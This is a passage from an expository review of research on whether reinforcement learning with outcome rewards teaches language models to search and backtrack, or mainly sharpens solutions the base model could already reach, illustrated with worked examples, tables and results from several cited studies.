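In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism by which reward could lengthen a search. It starts from the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, a difference they call the *verification–generation gap*. In Countdown, anyone who can do arithmetic can check whether an equation reaches the target, but finding the equation may take many tries.

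In their simplest model, a trace contains up to k attempts, each attempt fails independently with probability p, and the language model always recognises a correct answer. The whole trace therefore fails with probability p^k. If p is 0.9, one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts succeed 65% of the time and twenty succeed 88% of the time. Training can improve accuracy by making each guess better, which lowers p, or by raising k. Raising k does little for a language model that can't recognise a correct answer, because it has no basis for choosing among its guesses.

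Negative advantages push k up. In the Countdown group from the previous section, rollout 3 reached 57, gave 57 as its answer and received an advantage of −0.58. The token that ends the output shares this penalty, so the update makes stopping at that point less likely and some other continuation more likely. With the usual softmax output, the alternatives that were already likely gain the most. If "Not 50" was one of them, the model is now more likely to write it and try again. When a longer trace then succeeds, its positive advantage reinforces the extra attempt. SFT on correct solutions has no equivalent of this, because every example teaches the model to stop where the solution ended.

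To test the idea, Setlur and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that ignores all negative advantages. Without these penalties, the number of attempts per trace and trace length levelled off on Countdown, accuracy was lower, and the model tried fewer distinct equations over the course of training. Their version of GRPO weights all tokens equally, so the length bias that Liu and colleagues found in the original formula can't explain the difference.

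A second experiment suggests that penalties do more than delay the end of the output. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, is much better at checking Countdown equations than at finding them, but it has limited ability to check multi-digit multiplication. On Countdown, traces grew longer and accuracy rose as the token limit in training increased from 512 to 2,048, and models trained with limits of about 1,000 tokens or fewer kept improving when they had 8 to 16 times as many at test time. On multiplication, trace length fluctuated well below the limit, and 16 times as many tokens at test time improved accuracy by 2% at most. Setlur and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning after fine-tuning the model on multiplication traces that contained many checks. Traces became longer, and extra tokens at test time started to help.

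Reward can also teach a model to stop early. This happened when Setlur and colleagues trained on easy mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, because a trace that would have succeeded later counted as a failure. A limit of 16,000 tokens made the training signal too noisy, and 8,000 worked best. On harder problems, even 8,000 tokens led to shorter traces. They therefore trained on easy problems with the 8,000-token limit first, then on harder ones with a limit of 16,000. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025 from 35.5% to 43.8% with one attempt, and from 65.2% to 67.2% when one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough. Setlur and colleagues take the second gain as a sign that training did more than sharpen the model. However, that gain is much smaller than the first, and the model could already reason well before this training.

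The number of attempts grows in the Countdown experiments. Setlur and colleagues split each trace at blank lines and read the equations in each part, but they did not record whether a new attempt kept any work from an earlier one. Their formula also treats a trace as a series of separate guesses. A model that always started over would therefore fit both the formula and the data. *e3* makes a strong case that reward can teach a model to keep trying when checking is easy, but it leaves open whether reward also teaches it to return to an intermediate step.

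### Learning to retreat from a dead end

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that reward can teach this kind of return, in a model small enough to analyse completely. They treat reasoning as finding a path through a graph. One edge leads from a source to a fork, where W branches begin. Each branch passes through K stages and ends in a leaf, and each stage offers L parallel edges between the same two nodes. One of the leaves is the target. With W = 3, K = 3 and L = 5, the graph looks like this, with ═══ for five parallel edges:

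```
                 ┌── o═══o ── o═══o ── o═══o ── leaf 1
source ── fork ──┼── o═══o ── o═══o ── o═══o ── leaf 2
                 └── o═══o ── o═══o ── o═══o ── leaf 3
```

The model chooses each move using only the edge it has just travelled and the direction it came from. It has no information about which leaf is the target. Pretraining gives it the map, so at first it chooses among the edges at each node with equal probability. This makes retreat difficult. After a walk has turned round at a wrong leaf and crossed one stage backwards, one edge leads further back and five lead forward again, so the walk continues its retreat only one time in six.

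Further training changes the probability of keeping the same direction:

| Position of the walk | After pretraining | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going forward, entering a stage | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Going forward, leaving a stage | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Going back, entering a stage | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Going back, leaving a stage | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The SFT examples are shortest paths from the source to a leaf. They never go backwards, so training on them can't change the two lower rows. It even makes a failed retreat take longer, because a walk that turns forward by accident now goes all the way to the same dead end before it can try again, and these setbacks multiply over K stages.

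In RLVR, the model trains on its own walks, which include dead ends. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every step. After a wrong leaf, turning forward again wastes steps, while continuing back leads to the other branches, so the update eventually favours retreating. Early in training, however, the walk often reverses by accident, so a walk facing backwards halfway along a branch may not have visited the leaf behind it yet. At such points, the update can temporarily favour turning forward. As forward moves become reliable, accidental reversals disappear. Facing backwards then means that the leaf was wrong, and all four probabilities approach 1.

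The trained model needs on the order of WK steps to find a target after RLVR and on the order of WL^K after SFT. For the graph above, that is 9 versus 375, up to constants. The constants are large, particularly for SFT, so counting every step with the recurrence in Wei and Kim's proof gives an average of about 36 steps after RLVR and about 3,200 after SFT, nearly all of them spent trying to leave wrong branches.

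Although the reward is called an "outcome reward", only its length penalty distinguishes a good walk from a bad one. Every walk in this setting continues until it reaches the target, so the success term is always 1. The usual GRPO reward for mathematics has no length penalty. Wei and Kim expect that capping the length of a walk would have the same effect as the penalty, but they don't prove it.

Their result also depends on SFT examples that contain no dead ends, so it does not apply to all imitation. A further theorem, on distillation, shows that a pretrained model that imitates the RLVR-trained model's walks, including the retreats, also finds the target in a time of order WK. A model can thus learn to retreat by imitating text that contains retreats, and reinforcement learning adds a way to produce such text when nobody has written it. An outside program can also close much of the gap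 by stopping the SFT model from travelling the same edge twice in the same direction, which reduces the time to order WKL, or 45 for this graph.

### Learning depth-first search

Wei and Kim's one-layer model does not record which branches it has tried, so it may re-enter a wrong branch after leaving it. Depth-first search requires such a record. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can also learn to keep one through reward.

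The model must find a goal at one leaf of a tree that it can't see as a whole. Each node has either k children or none. At every step, the model sees which node it is on and whether that node is an internal node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It then moves up to the parent or down to one of the children. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

The network has two *attention heads*, components that retrieve information from earlier steps. The first head looks up earlier visits to the current node and lowers the score of every child the model has already tried. The second head reads the labels and raises the score of "up" at a wrong leaf but lowers it at an internal node. Suppose k is 3 and the model has tried one child of an internal node. The first head lowers that child's score and the second lowers the score of "up", so the model picks one of the other two children.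 Once the model has tried all three, the first head lowers their scores so much that "up" has the highest score despite the second head, and the model returns to the parent.

Yang and colleagues prove that training with a policy gradient (GRPO is one such method) produces these two heads from weights that all start at zero. The training has two stages. In the first, on trees of depth 1 (a root and its leaves), the model learns to go back up from a wrong leaf and to avoid children it has already tried. On deeper trees, its success rate still shrinks by roughly a factor of k with each extra level, because it hasn't learned to leave an internal node once every child has failed. That never happens in a tree of depth 1, where one of the root's children is always the goal. The second stage uses trees of depth 2, where it can happen. After this stage, the model succeeds with probability as close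 to 1 as desired on any such tree up to a depth fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues also ran small experiments on trees with three children per node and up to four levels, and the results broadly matched the theory.

A model has no reason to search in a good order unless the reward favours speed. When the goal is more likely to lie under some branches than others, a plain reward for success gives the same score to a search that tries the likely branches first and one that tries them last, because both always succeed. Yang and colleagues show that a discount, which shrinks the reward the later it comes, singles out the search that tries the likeliest branches first. The length penalty in Wei and Kim's proof has a similar effect.

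This is the clearest case in which reward alone produces a tree-shaped search, but much of the result depends on the setting. The environment labels every wrong leaf, so the model never has to detect whether a line of reasoning has failed. Repeating a move at the same node ends the episode at once, which strongly discourages retrying explored branches. In the second stage of the proof, Yang and colleagues also freeze three of the four groups of weights.

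Models can also learn to search without reinforcement learning. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search by imitating suitably chosen search traces. The trained model then searches unseen graphs, including graphs with loops, where it must track visited nodes to avoid going in circles.

### When reward can be earned without searching

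The proofs by Wei and Kim and by Yang and colleagues show that, in principle, rewarding only the final result can teach a network to backtrack without any examples of backtracking. Whether this happens in a large model depends partly on what else could earn the reward. In both proofs, the model has no information about where the target is, or at most has information that some branches are more likely than others. It can't learn to guess right the first time, so it has to explore. But a mathematics problem usually contains all the information needed to determine its answer, so a model can earn more reward by choosing better opening steps, without searching more.

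Setlur and colleagues simulated a very simple model that chose repeatedly among 100 actions, one of which was correct, and could stop at any time. Under GRPO, the average trace first grew from 15 actions to 45, because stopping became less likely. Once the model was finding the correct action regularly, it learned to choose it directly, and the traces shortened again. With the penalties removed, neither reward nor trace length increased. Setlur and colleagues didn't see the second phase in their language models, and they suggest that shortcuts to a correct answer are much harder to find in real problems. If they are right, search should last longest on problems where answers are easy to check but a good first guess is hard to learn.

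Large models also start training with habits from pretraining, while the models in the proofs start with a map or with nothing. And large models have to detect on their own that a line of reasoning is failing, which affects how much backtracking can save (a later section covers the theory of early error detection). Neither difference rules out the first view, but counts of attempts, or of the word "wait", can't confirm it for large models. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that a model returns to intermediate results more often after training than before, on problems where it still goes wrong often enough to need to backtrack.

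## The case that reward selects solutions the model could already reach

A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts can already reach a solution, though someone who asks only once will probably not see it. On the second of the three views, reinforcement learning raises the probability of correct solutions that the base model already writes occasionally, so that a single attempt does about as well as the best of many did before. The model doesn't need to learn a search procedure to improve in this way. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) gives a strong version of the view, in which training concentrates a model's samples on traces that were already likely under the base model and teaches it no fundamentally new way to reason.

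### Sharpening three solution paths

Suppose a base model has three ways of answering a problem, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A simple way to sharpen this distribution is to raise each probability to a power α and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With α = 2:

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Squared | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Divided by the sum, 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

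(The last row sums to 1.01 because of rounding.) The paths and their order are the same as before, but the model is now more likely to take the first path.

Whether this helps depends on which path is correct. If path 1 is correct on one problem and path 3 on another, squaring raises the average success rate of a single attempt (pass@1) from 35% to 38%. But the average chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds (pass@10) falls from 95% to 84%, because the sharpened model seldom writes path 3.

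### Base models with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other developers had trained by GRPO. They also tested DAPO-32B and Liu and colleagues' Oat-Zero-7B, both known for strong contest results. They used problems from six benchmarks, with k up to 128 or 1,024.

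The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, DAPO-32B and Oat-Zero-7B started nearly 30 points ahead and still lost their lead. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained counterpart solved. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already been fine-tuned.

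In a run of their own, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model doesn't always outperform the trained models at high k. Models trained with three of the six algorithms in this part of the study scored slightly above it at k = 256 on these problems (69.2% to 69.7%), and all six did on MATH500, an easier benchmark. But for all six algorithms, the trained model's success rate with one attempt (pass@1) was still more than 40 points below the base model's with 256 attempts (pass@256).

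Unlike the RLVR models, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces scored above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted. They conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can add new reasoning patterns, while current RLVR does not.

### Lucky guesses

At large values of k, a model may get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model whose answers vary widely also gets more distinct guesses than a trained model that keeps giving the same answers.

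Yue and colleagues read traces to check whether the models were guessing. On GSM8K, they took the problems that a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts and looked for at least one correct chain of thought per problem. They found one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. For AIME, they first removed the problems that the base model could occasionally get right without writing any reasoning, which left 18 of 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a correct chain for 5 of 6 (they set aside a seventh as ambiguous) and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing is hardly possible in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests, and the curves there looked much the same.

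These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result, but the AIME sample is tiny and the reading was not strict. One trace that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel. The problem is about residents who own rings, golf clubs and other items. The base model's first attempt gives a negative number of people, and its second reaches the contradiction 900 = 1924. The third uses a sound method and gets the right answer, 73, but the trace adds the ownership figures up to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905.

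Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's traces are to the base model. They used *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower when a model gives the text's tokens higher probabilities. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was in the lower part of its range on its own responses. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model could easily have written the trained model's responses, but the average can be low even when a few tokens are very unlikely. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, giving ten tokens a probability of 0.01 instead of 1 raises the perplexity by only about 5% but makes the whole trace 10²⁰ times less likely.

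### What a model can reach

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. If training only multiplies the probabilities of outputs, it can't add anything to the support, because zero times any factor is zero. But language models give every possible text some tiny probability, so this argument doesn't rule out any output. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses *empirical support*, the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. A model that fails a problem 8,192 times in a row may still be able to solve it, but with 95% confidence its success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

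Wu and colleagues also work out that, on a single question, an ideal reward update would multiply the probability of every correct output by the same factor and lower the probability of every wrong one. If only path 3 in the example above is correct, an update that gives it four times the weight of the others raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.5, whereas squaring lowered it to 0.11. Selecting for correctness and selecting for likelihood can thus have opposite effects on a path's probability. Under the ideal update, pass@k can't fall for any k, so any real loss of coverage must come from something the ideal leaves out. One likely cause is that a single network serves all questions, so a habit that helps on one question can make a rare solution to another less likely.

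### ProRL and combined skills

The best-known evidence against the selection view comes from *ProRL*, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning with GRPO. It keeps a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, so the penalty doesn't permanently hold the model near its starting point. *ProRL* argues that starting models catch up with the trained ones only in areas where their earlier training was already strong, and that long training can expand what a model solves elsewhere. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested this with thousands of attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL and its starting model both solved 2,388 and both missed 793. ProRL solved 48 that the starting model missed, but missed 175 that the starting model solved.

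Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. On graph-colouring problems with 20 vertices, the starting model solved none with one attempt and 90% with 4,096, while ProRL solved 88% with one and all of them with eight. On questions about family relationships, ProRL solved 84% with one attempt and the starting model solved 14%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 88% and the starting model solved all of them. Wu and colleagues compared eight models with their starting points, and losses outnumbered gains in all eight, though only narrowly in some. When they trained one base model on the same data with SFT and with reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning reduced the total number of questions solved on four of six benchmarks, while SFT reduced it on none.

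ProRL also started from a model that had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the model may already have been doing plenty of search. On mathematics problems, its average response length fell from 10,422 tokens to 6,479 as accuracy rose.

Another reply is that training can combine old skills into new ones. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, cite earlier work that found this, and on hard puzzles their own chess models learned moves they had almost never made before. Wu and colleagues suggest something similar for graph colouring, where a model may get each step right fairly often but seldom gets them all right in one attempt.

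A calculation shows why the two sides can describe the same change differently. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it produces a complete solution about once in a million attempts, and 8,192 attempts have less than a 1% chance of including one. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 36% of its attempts. The base model could already reach this solution in the sense that it gave it a nonzero probability, but no practical amount of sampling would have produced it. The claim that reward only selects solutions within reach is therefore testable only with a stated number of attempts, and it becomes weaker as that number grows because more solutions count as within reach.

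### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, sharpening the base model directly should give the same results. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing traces from p^α, where p is the base model's probability for a whole trace.

Sampling from p² differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each next token separately. Suppose paths 2 and 3 in the earlier example share their first step. Both first steps then have a probability of 0.5, and lowering the temperature keeps them equal. Sampling from p² raises the probability of path 1's first step to 0.66, because squaring favors a single likely solution over two less likely ones with the same total probability.

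Nobody can calculate p^α for every possible trace, so Karan and Du approximate it with an outside program:

1. The model extends its text by a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The program keeps or rejects the new version. It favours text that the base model finds more probable, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each version.
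4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model adds the next block.

The program never checks an answer. It does return to earlier points and try other continuations, but the rejected versions don't appear in the final trace. With α = 4, Karan and Du got these accuracies with one final answer per problem:

| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | p^α | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
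| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

On MATH500, sampling from p^α recovered about 87% of GRPO's gain but generated almost nine times as many tokens. This sampling method beat GRPO on programming, but the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. Lowering the temperature alone accounted for more than half of GRPO's gain on MATH500, which means much of the improvement came from making the base model's choices less random.

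The test provides little evidence about long searches. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 600 tokens on average before training and 671 after GRPO, so this GRPO model had not learned to write the long traces that reasoning models are known for.

### The dispute in 2026

*Power-SMC* (2026) reaches accuracy comparable to Karan and Du's power sampler and runs 7 to 40 times faster. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that p^α differs from the base distribution mainly at a few high-entropy positions, which resemble the forking tokens that matter in reinforcement learning.

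A harder test, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), gave evidence against the idea that training is sharpening of this kind. The paper compared Qwen3-4B-Base using Karan and Du's power sampler with the same model after GRPO. On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over always taking the most likely token.

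Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline, since Zhang and colleagues already sampled the base model at a fairly low temperature. Their GRPO model also wrote about 6,500 tokens per AIME problem, twice as many as the base model did. Text that long can be probable without being good reasoning. Power sampling raised the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

The same experiment supports the weaker claim that the base model could already reach the solutions. With one attempt at each of 120 AIME problems, the trained model solved 19.8%, about as many as the base model solved with four attempts (20.8%). With 256 attempts, the trained and base models solved nearly the same share, 61.4% and 61.6%.

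Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the traces but replaced its token with the trained model's whenever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. They replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the token-replacement hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, clearly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's own pass@256 therefore understates the value of its token choices, because its attempts also vary less from one another.

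As of October 2026, experiments by several groups, all on open models of at most 32 billion parameters, support the finding that starting models catch up with trained ones when given many attempts. The claim that training amounts to sampling from p^α looks much weaker for hard problems and long traces.

### How selection can change the shape of a trace

Pass@k, like the reward, depends only on the final answer, so none of these results can show how a trace is organised. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to studies of answer accuracy. It examines the traces themselves and finds that they become less varied after reinforcement learning. A later section covers these measurements.

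A model's answers can also become more uniform while its wording becomes more varied. Wu and colleagues measured entropy and found that ProRL's final answers were more concentrated than its starting model's, while its average uncertainty about the next token was higher. Changing a few tokens can also change the whole trace. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, replacing 4% of the tokens nearly doubled the average trace length, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, although the base model wrote the rest.

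Selection alone can make backtracking much more common. Suppose that, on some hard problem, 5% of a base model's traces backtrack and 40% of those succeed, while only 5% of the straight chains do. Out of 10,000 traces, 200 would succeed with backtracking and 475 without it. If training only removed the wrong traces, the share that backtrack would rise from 5% to about 30%, even though the base model could have written every remaining trace. A rise in backtracking after training is therefore compatible with both the search view and the selection view.

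To help tell them apart, researchers could compare only the correct traces on the same problem, before and after training. The ideal reward update multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor, so it leaves the mix among them unchanged. In this example, 30% of the base model's correct traces already backtrack, and selection by reward on this problem can't raise that share. If clearly more than 30% of the trained model's correct traces backtracked, something else must have contributed, such as a habit of backtracking learned on other problems.

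## The case that the traces only look like search

On the third view, a trace in which the model repeatedly reconsiders may not be a search in any useful sense. Supporters of this view claim that the exploration is unsystematic, because models skip branches, revisit dead ends and lose track of where they are. They also claim that the written exploration does little to produce the answer. These claims are independent, since a model could find the answer through an unsystematic search, or write out a systematic one but get its answer mostly some other way.

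### What a systematic search requires

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, treat a problem as a set of states with rules for moving between them, a starting state and one or more goals. They call an exploration systematic if it meets three conditions:

- **Validity:** every move follows the rules of the problem.
- **Effectiveness:** the trace reaches at least one goal.
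- **Necessity:** every state either helps to reach a goal or helps to rule out a dead end.

The straight chain for the Countdown puzzle meets all three conditions, so a trace can be systematic without branching. A careful search that runs out of tokens just before reaching the goal fails the second condition. The definition therefore describes efficient and successful exploration, whether or not it is tree-shaped.

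Lu and colleagues picked eight tasks with well-defined steps, including the Game of 24 and listing every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. They made the models write each step in a fixed format so that a program could check it. The failures fall into three groups:

- **Invalid exploration:** the model makes an illegal move (such as using a number twice), skips part of the problem, or backtracks to the wrong state.
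- **Unnecessary exploration:** the model returns to states it has already explored, or repeats the same steps without end.
- **Evaluation errors:** the model works from an outdated state, miscalculates, or gives a conclusion that contradicts its own trace.

In one Game of 24, the numbers were 12, 13, 2 and 8, which can be solved with 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). A model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19. Another cycled through the same two ideas 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

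A small tendency to skip branches does much more damage in a deep search than in a shallow one. Suppose the search tree has two branches at each decision and is d levels deep, m of its leaves are solutions, and the model keeps the branch it needs with probability q each time. Lu and colleagues give the probability of finding at least one solution as

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.9, this works out as follows:

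| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 40 | 2% | 15% |

A model that wanders can look nearly perfect on a benchmark that contains only shallow problems with several solutions each. The formula treats the solutions as independent, although a model that skips a branch misses every solution on it.

Lu and colleagues then asked six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to list the distinct orderings, and measured the share each model found. The share fell for all six as the number of orderings grew, and it fell sooner for the smaller models. These models date from early 2025, so the results may not describe current ones. The decline also doesn't show that the models skipped branches, since any small chance of error per step would produce a curve of this shape. And without a comparison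 from before reinforcement learning, the experiment can't show whether training made the exploration more or less systematic.

### Why reasoning models repeat themselves

Some returns to an earlier point happen because the model fails to find a way forward. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 words or tokens) appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, where a model always writes the likeliest next token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, the model whose traces it was trained on, looped in only 4%. Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning, because a student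 that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced the effect with a simple graph. A start node leads to a root, five separate paths lead away from the root, and one of them ends at the goal. In the training traces, a walk moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 at each node and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the root is hard. A model that can't tell the five paths apart spreads the 0.7 evenly among them, giving each 0.14. That is less than the 0.3 for jumping back, so at temperature 0 the model jumps back every time it reaches the root. A small transformer they trained on such traces often behaved this way, and at temperature 0 it reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random.

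Loops also appeared when no choice was hard to learn. In a second version, each training walk followed a random path to its end and returned to the start if the path was wrong. The trained model gave some paths slightly higher probability than others, and these differences persisted from one visit to the next. At temperature 0, it entered its most-visited path about 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases. With some randomness in its choices, it reached the goal about 99% of the time. Pipis and colleagues then changed the training walks to favour paths not yet tried, and the new model succeeded every time at temperature 0 without repeating a path. So a transformer can learn to avoid repetition from training text that avoids it.

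A real trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B resembles the second version. The model makes a mistake about the last digit of a number, reaches a contradiction, restarts the analysis and makes the same mistake again. It repeats this for several rounds without trying anything new.

Looping mostly disappears at the higher temperatures that developers recommend, so it is an extreme case. There is also little evidence that reinforcement learning causes or reduces it. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of responses at temperature 0, and a version with a light round of reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

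### How often reflection changes the answer

If written exploration produces the answer, later passages in a trace should sometimes change it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (*First Try Matters*, 2025) looked for such changes in 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used another language model to find every line that gave a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of its choices. They counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection.

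More than 90% of reflections ended with the answer the model already had. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens across models, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training raised the accuracy of the first candidate answer by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflections by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Both models had already been trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when reinforcement learning is applied directly to a base model. Still, it is some of the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can improve accuracy without improving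 a model's ability to correct a finished answer.

Training models to imitate reasoning traces gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues cut the traces off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, and kept the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Raising the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100% didn't make the models better at correcting themselves.

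However, "first try" here means the first complete answer, not the first approach. A model that abandons two methods halfway and gets an answer from a third has done all its searching before it gives that first answer. Kang and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence about checking a finished answer but weak evidence about backtracking before reaching one.

### Changes of approach during GRPO training

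d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in the trace. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour (a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way), and two larger models on mathematics alone. Every 50 training steps, they sampled eight responses per problem at each of four temperatures. GPT-4o then judged whether each trace contained a shift in strategy, and its judgements agreed well with those of human reviewers.

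Across more than a million traces, 6.31% contained a shift, and shifts did not become more common with training. Traces with a shift were also less accurate on mathematics:

| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

Part of this gap arises because models change approach more often on problems they find hard. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem and the temperature, the gap for the smallest model shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't establish their claim that shifts are generally harmful, because even on a single problem, shifts may occur mostly in traces that had already gone wrong.

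The gains from training were also modest. The smallest model's accuracy on mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, and it almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, although about five in six of its shifts came from those puzzles. Shifts stayed rare, which is good evidence that GRPO doesn't always produce them, but this finding may not apply to a run that changes a model as much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did.

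A model that seldom benefits from its own changes of approach can apparently still benefit from a prompt to reconsider. After a first response, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted the model again, telling it to wait and reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Some of the gain may come from having a second pass rather than from the instruction to reconsider.

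### Traces that belong to another problem

The studies of reflection and changes of approach examined traces in ordinary prose, which has no fixed rules that would let a program check every step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* by training 0.5-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. The training traces came from A\*, a search algorithm that always continues from the discovered cell with the lowest total of distance already travelled and estimated distance left. Each line of a trace records a cell that the algorithm has discovered or finished with, so a program can check whether the trace is a real A\* search of the maze.

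The models often gave a correct path after an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the training traces between mazes, so that each maze came with its correct path but a search trace from a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched traces performed about as well as those trained on the right ones, and often better on kinds of maze not seen in training. When they applied GRPO, accuracy rose, but the validity of the traces did not consistently improve and in some cases fell. This fits a reward that depends only on the final path.

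This is the strongest evidence that text that looks like a search can help a model without being a search of the problem at hand. A gain from training on search traces, like the one Gandhi and colleagues found, therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model uses its trace to search. But the models were small and were trained only on mazes. A large pretrained model has already learned what the words in its trace mean, and may rely on them more.

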